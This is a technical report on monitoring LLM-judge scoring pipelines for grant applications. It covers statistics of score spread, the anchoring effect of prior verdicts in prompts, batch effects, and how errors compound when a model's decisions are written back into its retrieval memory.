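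Case variance can also include differences unrelated to merit. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times each. Run variance was 7.8% of the total, but another 14.3% came from particular models favouring or marking down particular essays. In a pipeline with only one model, those preferences would appear as case variance. Thelwall and colleagues found an extreme example in one set of 524 grant applications. With the long instructions, scores from the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had a standard deviation of 1.59, about twice the human reviewers' 0.82. Scores from Gemma 3 27B had a standard deviation of 0.29, yet that model ranked applications much better overall.

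### Measures of spread

The next table gives five measures before and after the fall from 1.8 to 1.1. Each measure would lie within its normal range in about 95% of samples from an unchanged pipeline. For the intraclass correlation, a sample is 50 applications with three runs each. For the other measures, it is one day's 200 scores.

| Measure | Before | After | Normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.80 | 1.10 | 1.62 to 1.98 |
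| Interquartile range | 2.43 | 1.48 | 2.04 to 2.82 |
| Share at the commonest whole-number score | 22% | 35% | 16% to 27% |
| Entropy of verdicts, in bits | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.84 to 0.94 |

The standard deviation is the most precise of these measures when scores are roughly normal, but a few odd scores can distort it. If a file error gave four of the day's 200 applications a score of 0, the standard deviation after the fall would be about 1.4 instead of 1.1. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, would hardly change. However, it needs about 2.7 times as many scores to be equally precise, moves in jumps when scores are whole numbers, and ignores the extremes. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model rated how flattering responses were, from −10 to +10. For one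 group, the interquartile range was 0 although the standard deviation was 2.69.

For pipelines that return whole-number scores, a useful check is the share of applications that receive the most common score. It is easy to explain and quickly detects a model that has started to give nearly every application a 6. It does not detect a narrowing in the spread of scores if that share stays the same.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a verdict is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of cases with each verdict. Entropy is 0 if every case gets the same verdict, and 1 bit if cases split evenly between two verdicts. With only two verdicts, entropy depends entirely on the funding rate, so it adds nothing to a chart of that rate. It is more useful for a pipeline that can fund a case, reject it or refer it to a person.

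The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance in scores that is due to differences between cases, and the operator needs repeated runs of the same cases to calculate it. A high value means that the scores are repeatable, but they can still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 responses three times each. The three scores were identical for 97.3% of responses with one model and 92.3% with the other, but the models' correlations with average human scores were only 0.275 and 0.340. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in their scores doesn't explain the low correlations.

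Analysts also use intraclass correlations to compare a model with human raters, but they must choose which version to use. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports one version for consistency and another for absolute agreement. A model that scores every application exactly one point below the human score has perfect consistency but imperfect absolute agreement.

Rank correlation with human scores is the most direct check on discrimination. It compares the order of the cases and ignores the distances between them, so it can stay high when the spread is small. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had three models mark scientific plots from 100 submissions. The standard deviation was 15.0 percentage points for the models' marks and 21.8 for the human marks, but the models' rank correlations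 with the human marks were between 0.84 and 0.91. Such narrowing would do little harm if the foundation funded the top 66 applications each day, but it could change many verdicts if the cut-off were fixed.

### Testing and charting the spread

The simplest test of a change in spread is the variance ratio, F = s²_ref / s²_new. If the pipeline has not changed and scores are normally distributed, F will be above 1.32 or below 1/1.32 in 5% of comparisons between two days with 200 scores each. The fall in standard deviation from 1.8 to 1.1 gives an F of 2.68. However, the test depends heavily on the assumption of normality. If the scores followed a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails, the test would flag an unchanged pipeline in about one comparison in five.

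The Brown–Forsythe test is safer. The operator replaces each score with its absolute distance from its period's median, then tests whether the average distance differs between periods. In the example, the average distance falls from 1.44 to 0.88, and the test statistic is about 39, above the 5% critical value of 3.9. If the scores are whole numbers with many ties, the operator should use a permutation test on the same distances.

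The s chart is a control chart for the daily standard deviation, with limits three standard errors on either side of the reference value. For 200 scores a day, the limits are 1.53 and 2.07. A fall to 1.1 would almost certainly cause an alarm on the first day, but a fall to 1.6 would take about five days on average to cause one. This chart is best read before the chart of daily means, because the limits on the means are correct only if the standard deviation has not changed.

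### Yes/no verdicts and the ends of the scale

For yes/no verdicts, the mean determines the variance. If funding counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the mean is the funding rate p and the variance is p(1 − p). If the funding rate falls from 33% to 23%, the variance falls from 0.22 to 0.18. An operator with only the verdicts therefore cannot tell whether the scores narrowed or the model became stricter.

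Repeated runs on the same cases can separate the variance between cases from the variance between runs. Suppose one pipeline always funds the same third of applications and another gives every application a one-in-three chance. Both have a funding rate of 33%, a variance of 0.22 and an entropy of 0.92 bits, but all the variance is between cases in the first pipeline and between runs in the second. Rerunning 50 applications a few times would show the difference.

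Scores on a longer scale have a similar problem near the ends. If the foundation's model started scoring every application 2.5 points higher, and the software recorded anything above 10 as 10, the mean would rise to about 8.5 and the standard deviation would fall to about 1.4. About 24% of applications would get exactly 10, so the pipeline could no longer tell the best ones apart, though it would distinguish among the rest as well as before. An operator should therefore check the mean and the share of scores at each end of the scale before interpreting a fall in spread.

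### Central tendency in AI raters

Central tendency is a rater's habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Psychologists have long studied it in people. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in multimodal models, which can read images as well as text. The models scored the Clock Drawing Test, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Scores run from 0, for a drawing not recognizable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one, and low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment.

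The researchers took 597 clock drawings from a large US study of older people, 100 for each human-assigned score from 1 to 5 and 97 for a score of 0. They compared four commercial models, including GPT-5, with image models that they had trained on other drawings from the same study. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of drawings, about the same as the best trained model (91%). But it gave the correct score to only 35% of the 0s and 22% of the 5s. It scored 57 of the 97 0s as 1, and 60 of the 100 5s as 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to 3 of the 100 5s. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on 386 drawings from Thailand.

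Any error on a 0 or a 5 has to be towards the middle, so these counts are weaker evidence than they look. The comparison with the trained model is more informative. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings, against 25.6% for the trained model, although its errors were also larger overall (0.67 points on average, against 0.52). GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, more than the 22 it correctly gave a 5. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a scoring habit, since the model was clearly able to use the top score, but it looks at least as much like difficulty in telling 4s from 5s.

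Adding 30 example drawings to the prompt, five for each score, reduced GPT-5's average error to 0.56 and raised its accuracy on the 5s from 22% to 52%. Accuracy on the 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the prompt's medical language, to test whether it was making the model cautious, made the scores worse, with an average error of 0.82 and only 5% of the 5s correct.

The effect on screening depended on the cut-off. The study counted a score of 3 or less as impaired, so moving a 0 to 1 or a 5 to 4 did not change the classification, but moving a 4 to 3 did. GPT-5 flagged 88% of the impaired drawings and cleared 81% of the others, while the best trained model flagged 91% and cleared 85%. Gemini flagged 99% of the impaired drawings but cleared only 28% of the others. It scored the rest of those 4s and 5s as 3 or below, so using it for screening would send many healthy people for further tests.

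Central tendency is not universal. Sunkavalli's 12 models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores, on a 1,000-point scale, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is regression to the mean, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that a generous marker scored too high, and a fair second marker would tend to score the group lower. To reduce this effect, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays with two human raters, sorted the essays by one rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the other's. The compression was clear in two sets, absent in one and reversed in one. The clock drawings had only one reference score each, so regression to the mean could account for part of that result too.

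All these comparisons show that models' scores were more compressed than people's at a single point in time. They don't show that the compression grows as a pipeline runs. If a model has rarely given 0s or 10s since its first day, its baseline spread is already narrow, and variance collapse would be a further fall from that baseline. Each pipeline therefore needs its own reference value for the standard deviation and, ideally, for the case and run variances.

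### Harmless causes of lower variance

The harmless explanations predict different results when the operator rescores a sample of applications from the reference period. When the model rescores an application, the search must skip that application's old record so that the model doesn't see the earlier score.

| Explanation | Case variance on old applications | Run variance | Rank correlation with human scores on old applications |
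|---|---|---|---|
| More uniform cases | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lower sampling temperature | Nearly unchanged | Falls | Nearly unchanged |
| Clearer rubric | May fall | Usually falls | Holds or rises |
| Same order on a narrower scale | Falls | Falls in proportion | Unchanged |
| Lost discrimination | Usually falls | May go either way | Falls |

The easiest explanation to test is that the cases have become more uniform. Applicants who use the same writing tools may send in proposals that really are more alike. The test is to rescore 200 old applications with the current pipeline. If the standard deviation of their scores is still about 1.8, the cases have changed, but if it has fallen to about 1.1, the pipeline has changed. Human scores for a sample of new applications should also be closer together if the cases have become more uniform.

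Relying only on the rank correlation for new applications is unsafe because a narrower range of cases lowers the correlation even when the model is as good as before. Under the usual linear assumptions, a correlation of 0.50 would fall to about 0.33 if the standard deviation dropped from 1.8 to 1.1 because only middling applications arrived.

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, a model scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation between runs was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation with the intended level of flattery stayed at about 0.88. This was an easy test because the responses ranged from hostile to fawning. Applications close to a cut-off would be harder to rank.

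Sunkavalli found that a temperature of 0.7, compared with 0, accounted for between 38% and 100% of the run variance, depending on the model. Average scores moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. But changing the temperature does not always change the variance. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model's ratings were almost equally consistent at temperatures from 0 to 2, because it gave nearly all the probability to one answer. The operator should therefore confirm that the run variance has fallen before concluding that the temperature is the cause.

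Less noise can also make scores less useful. Thelwall and colleagues point out that four scores of 4 and one of 5 average 4.2, which suggests that a proposal is slightly better than a 4. With no randomness, all five scores would probably be 4. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), turning off random sampling reduced two models' accuracy, as measured against human judgments.

A clearer rubric is the hardest explanation to confirm, because it can change both variances. A more detailed rubric also does not guarantee better scoring. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared full rubrics with prompts that gave little more than the scale and the names of any separate traits. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric raised agreement with human scores from 0.53 to 0.60 when the model gave one overall score, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 when the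 model scored six traits separately, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark 55 scripts of short physics essays. Adding five marked example scripts to the marking guidance reduced the standard deviation from 9.8 to 4.3 marks out of 100, below the human markers' 6.1. The average error of the models' combined mark fell from 12.9 to 3.2. The rank correlation with the human marks was about zero both before and after, so the error fell because the models' marks moved closer to the human average, not because the models ordered the essays any better. The human markers barely agreed on the order themselves, with an average correlation of 0.05, so this task could not show whether the models had become worse at telling stronger essays from weaker ones.

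To test a new rubric, the foundation could score the same human-scored applications with the old and new versions and compare how well each version's scores rank-correlate with the human scores. This needs a large sample. Thelwall and colleagues' best model had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' mean scores. With 200 applications, the 95% confidence interval around that figure would run from about 0.13 to 0.38. Using the same applications for both versions makes the comparison more precise, but confirming a moderate drop in correlation could still take several hundred human-scored applications.

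## How an earlier verdict in view changes the next one

Each prompt to the foundation's model includes five retrieved records with the scores of earlier applications. If an applicant revises and resubmits a rejected proposal, one of those records will probably be the old version. Anchoring could then pull the new score towards the old one, even if the revision is much better.

### A random score in the prompt

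In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the acceptance mark. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts to be competent but unexceptional, with five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering.

Each model saw three versions of the prompt. The plain version contained the task, the text and the rubric. The revision version added a note that the text was a revision. The full version added an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. Every prior score was therefore below the acceptance mark, as it would be in a workflow that sends only rejected texts back for revision. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, prompt version and temperature, using four temperatures. Of the 192,000 attempted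 evaluations, 185,271 returned a usable score.

The table shows how results with the full version differed from results with the plain one.

| Model | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
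| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight models, though only barely for two. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect, and the two rises in acceptance could be chance. Similar falls in score changed acceptance by very different amounts because the models differed in how many of their scores were just above 4. GPT-4.1's fall would equal about 0.8 points on the foundation's 10-point scale. If every application lost that much, the funding rate would drop from 33% to 19%, and the foundation would make 37 grants a day instead of 66.

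The effect was weak for code review, where scores fell by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other tasks. The effect was about the same at all four temperatures, so an operator can't remove it by lowering the temperature.

The texts never changed and the prior scores were random, so a prior score contained no information about its text. If the models had judged each text independently, the mean scores would have been the same in all three versions. The experiment shows that the prior scores influenced the models, but not that the models reasoned badly, because the prompt presented the prior scores as real evaluations. A sensible human reviewer might also mark a text down after hearing that a colleague gave it 2 out of 5.

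The comparison also can't show how much of the fall was due to the prior score. The full version also added an attempt number and changed the metadata layout, and either change could have lowered the scores. A version with the same layout but an irrelevant number in place of the prior score would help separate these effects. Every prior score was below 4, so the results don't show whether a high one would raise scores.

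### Whether the exact number matters

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4.1's scoring of one creative-writing text where the effect was strong. The mean score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full metadata. With the plain prompt, the model gave a 93% probability to 5 as the first digit of the score. With the full metadata, that probability was practically zero and a 4 was almost certain, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. They call this a threshold-like response because adding the metadata changed the score a lot, but changing the prior score made little further difference.

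This pattern may not be general. It appeared partially in Llama 3.2 3B, and the two larger Llama models hardly responded. The first digit also stays the same when a score changes from 4.5 to 4.2. On a summarization text, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, which is ordinary anchoring. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that an old score is harmless because it is nearly right, or that rounding it would help.

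### Old labels and failed corrections

The same researchers tested category labels on 441 items from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. People had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 judged those 222 items with the plain prompt, it corrected 48. When the prompt also included the classifier's wrong label and the other metadata, it corrected only 25, or 48% fewer.

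The classifier had been right about the other 219 items, and the researchers gave each of these a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of them correctly with the plain prompt. With the metadata, it changed 17 of those 167 judgments (10.18%) to the assigned wrong label, and its accuracy on the 219 items fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

Seeing its own first answer can also make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that received advice changed its answer 33.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

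Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two instructions that might help. In one, they told the model to work through the rubric step by step before scoring, and in the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. On the summarization text, the metadata lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 with neither instruction, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. With the warning, the score no longer followed the exact prior value, but the metadata still lowered it overall.

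The warning worked better on the company's data. Accuracy on the 219 items was 74.4% both with and without the metadata, and only 7 of 163 correct judgments changed to the wrong label. With step-by-step reasoning, 20 of 149 changed, which is not clearly different from the result with no instruction. An operator would have to test a warning on each task, so it is simpler to leave out metadata that the decision doesn't need.

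### When an earlier decision helps

A written rubric rarely settles every case, so showing a model earlier decisions can help it give nearly identical applications the same verdict. An earlier score can also reduce noise. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which anchors improved human raters' calibration when individual ratings were noisy.

By the foundation's figures, if the model moved its new score halfway towards an independent earlier score of the same application, the run variance would fall from 0.36 to 0.18. But if the earlier score belonged to an unrelated application, the same move would raise the mean squared error, measured from the long-run average score of the application being scored, from 0.36 to 1.62. To get the lower variance without that risk, the foundation could have the model score the application twice, with the first score hidden from the second run, and average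 the two scores in ordinary code.

Past cases can also show how a rule applies. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 24 invented cases that each depended on one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. Its accuracy was 79.9% with no past cases, 93.8% with three correctly labelled ones and 81.2% when the labels were wrong. With so few cases, the difference between right and wrong labels could be chance. They also cite Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, who found that in most of the communities they studied, past decisions guided new ones towards the right answer better than general rules did.

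### Past verdicts and past facts

Yao and colleagues varied the facts and the verdicts of past cases separately. They wrote refund and claim requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, and kept the 65 requests that DeepSeek approved on some tries and denied on others. They gave the model each request with three past cases, all near-copies of the request with a few details changed.

In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for games played for less than two hours. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six tries when the records showed the three similar cases as denied, and in all six when they showed the same cases as approved. Across the 65 requests, changing the recorded verdicts from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6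 Luna's by 32.7 points.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no verdicts shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower beside past cases that deserved approval than beside past cases that deserved denial. A customer who played for three hours may look worse next to three who stayed under the playtime limit. The effect was about the same for requests that human annotators would have approved (−24.6 points) as for those they would have denied (−23.3), so it was not simply a correction towards the right answer.

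Similarity seems to determine which effect is stronger. With near-copies and correct labels, DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests when shown past approvals and 28.7% when shown past denials, so the verdicts had more influence than the facts. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the verdicts shrank to 9.0 points, with an interval that reached zero, while the effect of the facts was still −22.3 points. If the two effects add up, past approvals would lower the approval rate by about 13 points. For the foundation, this suggests that the decision on a resubmitted proposal would move towards its old verdict, whereas the decision on a proposal shown with only loosely related past cases might move away from their verdicts.

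These results are for close calls. DeepSeek had mostly decided the requests outside the selected 65 the same way every time, and for those requests, changing the verdicts on another request's past cases moved approval by only 4.0 points.

Newer models may be less susceptible to some kinds of influence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no bandwagon bias, the tendency to favour an answer because others reportedly prefer it, in the 2026 language models it tested as judges. All eight models in the experiment with random scores are older than those models. But recorded verdicts strongly influenced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are both recent.

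### Leaning away from the last verdict

People who decide cases in sequence are often less likely to make the same decision twice in a row. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. For pitches in the same location, baseball umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike, and the effect more than doubled near the edge of the strike zone. In an experiment with loan officers in India, the order of cases reversed up to 9% of decisions among officers with moderate approval rates and no strong incentive to be accurate.

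One explanation is a contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks weak after an excellent one. Another is the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect good and bad cases to alternate, so after an approval they expect the next case to be weaker before they have read it. Asylum and loan decisions depended on the previous verdict, but among cases that followed the same verdict, they did not depend on how strong the previous case had been. This favours the gambler's fallacy, though contrast could still be part of the explanation because the measures of strength were imprecise.

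Language models show a similar pattern. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa2-13B gave the same documents lower relevance scores after highly relevant documents than after irrelevant ones. LLaMa2-70B did so only in the shortest batches and did the reverse in the longest.

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) used a task much like the foundation's. Three models accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Each batch presented all 30 in one prompt, in a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those after an acceptance.

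Part of that gap has nothing to do with the model. Each proposal appeared once per batch, so after a good one the remaining proposals were slightly weaker on average. This can explain at most 3.4 of the 6.4 points. To allow for it, Li and Ding fitted a model that includes each proposal's quality. In its simplest form, if P is the probability of acceptance, then

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ + βy + γf + u

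Here θ is the proposal's quality, y is 1 if the model accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, f is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 otherwise, and u is how lenient the model was in that batch. The estimate of β was negative for Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so all three were less likely to accept a proposal if they had accepted the previous one. The formula doesn't separate the effect of the previous verdict from the effect of the previous proposal's text, so either could be the cause.

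Differences between whole batches could matter more. For GPT-5.4-mini, u had a standard deviation of about 1.08. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in an average batch would have a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter.

Longer runs of one-sided verdicts also change later ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes/no judgments after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges. The most common answer differed from the answer given without history in 15.3% of comparisons, though chance would account for some of these. The shift was about twice as large for items on which a model was already uncertain, and 50 exchanges had no more effect than five. Code review was the most affected task, although it was the least affected in the experiment with random scores. Temkit concludes that models follow their earlier answers,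 but the paper's bias score, as defined, implies the opposite for runs of "no", so the direction of the shift remains unclear.

### Many cases in one prompt

Operators put many cases in one prompt to save money, since the model then reads the instructions only once. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how this affects individual verdicts. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. When the same items went into new random batches, 11% to 22% of decisions changed on two ambiguous tasks, judging harmful comments and grading short answers. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4% of decisions. For four larger models, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions. On an easy task, predicting star ratings from reviews, new batches changed only 3% to 4% of the five smaller models' decisions.

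These effects barely changed accuracy. On the two ambiguous tasks, a standard measure of how well scores separate positive from negative cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) changed by between −0.033 and +0.010. The batches would therefore probably have passed a check against human labels, even though many people would have received a different verdict if their cases had been batched with different ones.

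Small influences on scores can change many verdicts because some scores are always close to the cut-off. If differences between batches account for a share D of the total variance of scores, and scores are normally distributed, the share of verdicts that differ between two random batches is approximately

(√(2D) / π) × e^(−h²/2)

where h is the distance from the mean to the cut-off in standard deviations, or 0.44 for the foundation. If D is only 1%, about 4% of verdicts would differ, or eight applications a day. If D is 10%, about 26 would. The mean, the standard deviation and the expected number of grants would be the same in both batches, so no comparison of score distributions would reveal the problem.

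Xie and Alanwar also edited the models' answers partway through to find the source of the influence. On the ambiguous tasks, replacing only the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23% of later decisions, and replacing only the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. Taking the majority verdict from 15 random batches helped only a little. It still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases, and neither verdict was consistently closer to the human labels.

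Scoring cases in batches instead of one at a time can also shift the overall level of scores. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro gave much lower scores in batches, except at the very start of a batch, while GPT-4o's scores hardly changed. The direction of the shift can also depend on the cases. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) found that batches made a Llama model more inclusive in reviews with a lopsided mix of relevant and irrelevant papers, but stricter in the one review where the mix was nearly even.

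Xie and Alanwar recommend putting each ambiguous case in its own prompt and caching the shared instructions, so that the provider charges less to reread them. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each case takes 3,000, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. A case then costs as much as 3,200 normal input tokens in its own prompt and 3,080 in a batch of 25 without caching, a difference of about 4%. Separate prompts stop the cases in a batch from influencing each other, but each prompt will still include any old verdicts that the pipeline retrieves from its memory store.

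## What happens when decisions are written back into memory

When a pipeline retrieves its own stored scores for later applications, the influence of one record can pass from decision to decision. If an old record raises a new score by half a point, the new score is stored and can raise later ones. Experiments with a single prior score or verdict measure one step of this loop. An operator also needs to know whether the influence fades or builds up over thousands of steps.

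### A simple model of the loop

Let mₜ be the score that application number t would get if the prompt contained no records. Call this the application's own merit, although it includes some run-to-run noise. Let aₜ be the average of the stored scores that the model reads. Suppose the final score is a weighted average of the two:

sₜ = (1 − λ)mₜ + λaₜ

The weight λ ranges from 0, where the stored scores have no influence, to 1, where the model only repeats them. With λ = 0.3, an application whose own merit is 8 and whose retrieved records average 6 gets a score of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4.

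This model is illustrative. Language models do not actually average scores, and nobody has measured λ for a grant pipeline. But 0.3 is plausible, since in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1's score for one text rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. The calculations below assume that own merits are independent, with the foundation's usual mean of 6.2 and standard deviation σ of 1.8.

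Suppose the model reads a long history, such as the average of the last 1,000 scores. That average hardly varies, so aₜ is practically constant at 6.2, and the only part of the score that still varies is (1 − λ)mₜ. The standard deviation therefore shrinks to

(1 − λ)σ = 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26

The funding rate falls from 33% to 26%, and the foundation makes 53 grants a day instead of 66. An application now needs an own merit of 7.34 to score 7. The applications keep the same order, so the narrowing does harm only because the cut-off is fixed. Reading five records picked at random has nearly the same effect, with a standard deviation of 1.27. If the search tends to retrieve applications of similar quality, the scores narrow less, because strong applications appear beside other high scores.

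Now suppose the model reads only the previous score, so that aₜ = sₜ₋₁. After a while the variance of the scores settles at some value v. The new application's merit is independent of the previous score, so the two variances add:

v = (1 − λ)²σ² + λ²v

Solving for v gives

v / σ² = (1 − λ)² / (1 − λ²) = (1 − λ) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 0.3 the ratio is 0.54, and the standard deviation is 1.32. The correlation between neighbouring scores equals λ, because the previous score enters the new one with that weight and both have the same variance. The correlation between scores two places apart is λ², or 0.09. An application has a 51% chance of funding after a 9 and a 12% chance after a 4. A check for correlation between neighbours would detect this loop but would miss the one with a long history, where only the spread changes.

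### How a bias grows and how slowly an error fades

Memory also amplifies a constant bias. Suppose a change to the prompt adds b = 0.2 to every score, and the model reads only the previous score. The first score after the change is 0.2 too high. The next gets the same 0.2 directly and another 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 from the record, which makes 0.26. The one after that is 0.278 too high. The total approaches

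b(1 + λ + λ² + …) = b / (1 − λ)

which is 0.29 at λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.8, the same bias of 0.2 would grow to a full point.

A model that reads a long history ends up with the same bias, because the mean score has to be consistent with the average of the records. The mean would be 6.49 and the standard deviation 1.26. Charts of both would show a clear change, but the foundation would make 68 grants a day, almost as many as before, because the effects of the higher mean and the narrower spread nearly cancel at the cut-off. Most of the grants would go to the same applicants.

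An early error lasts much longer if the model reads the average of everything in an ever-growing store. Suppose a faulty prompt made all 200 scores on the first day one point too high, and an engineer corrected it overnight. Let dₙ be the amount by which the store's average is too high when it holds n records. The next score will on average be λdₙ too high. This is less than dₙ, so adding it brings the average down a little:

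dₙ₊₁ = dₙ + (λdₙ − dₙ) / (n + 1) = dₙ [1 − (1 − λ) / (n + 1)]

Multiplying many of these factors together shows that the error in the store shrinks approximately as t^(−(1 − λ)), where t is the number of days of records. The error in new scores is λ times the error in the store.

| Days of records | Error in store, λ = 0.3 | Error in new scores, λ = 0.3 | Error in store, λ = 0.8 | Error in new scores, λ = 0.8 |
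|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 365 | 0.02 | Less than 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The store has to grow to 2.7 times its size to halve the error at λ = 0.3, and to 32 times its size at λ = 0.8. If the model read only the previous score, each decision would multiply the error by λ, and at λ = 0.3 the error would be negligible after five applications.

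A bias that begins late also builds up slowly. If the store already holds 100 days of records when the bias of 0.2 begins, new scores will be 0.2 too high at first, 0.23 too high after another 100 days, and eventually 0.29 too high. An operator could easily attribute the slow rise to a change in the applicants.

λ can also be negative. Yao and colleagues found that strong past cases made a new case look weaker when the records showed no verdicts. With λ = −0.3 and a long history, the standard deviation would rise to 2.34 and a bias of 0.2 would settle at 0.15. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a memory always makes scores more alike.

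### When errors reinforce themselves

In the λ model, an error fades as long as λ is below 1, because each new score repeats only a fixed fraction of it. Real models may copy a wrong record much more readily when most other records agree with it. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with five small language models that answered the same question about an invented company 150 times. The store began with ten records, nine of which contained a figure with one wrong digit. At each step, the software retrieved eight records at random, the model answered, and the software added the answer to the store.

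Of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly true ones, and only eight in between, so the average was a poor description of nearly every run. Two copies of a pipeline could start with the same store and reach opposite answers because of a few chance retrievals near the beginning.

The runs separated because the models became more likely to give the wrong figure as the number of wrong records among the eight increased. To check this, Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a rule that gave the wrong answer with a fixed probability, whatever it retrieved. When that probability was 30%, 113 of 300 simulated runs ended in the middle range. A pipeline's borderline verdicts could separate in a similar way if a few early rejections became precedents for later ones.

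The rates would not carry over to the foundation, because the models had no way of knowing the invented figure, whereas a grant application contains evidence of its own merit. When every retrieved record supported the same false answer, the chance that a model copied it was close to 100% for the invented company. In a version with 36 real facts, the chance was 71% for the facts the models knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. The retrieval method also affected the results. When one in ten records in the store was false at the start, ranking records by similarity instead of drawing them at random changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

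### Following stored examples

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents that retrieve their own past work as examples. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about health records, AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networked devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Each agent worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four rules for adding records to memory.

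With fixed memory, the agent kept only its 100 or 180 starting examples. Under the "add all" rule, it stored every result. Under the coarse rule, a language model decided which results to store. Under the strict rule, the agent stored only results that passed a comparison with the correct answer. This comparison stood in for a careful human reviewer.

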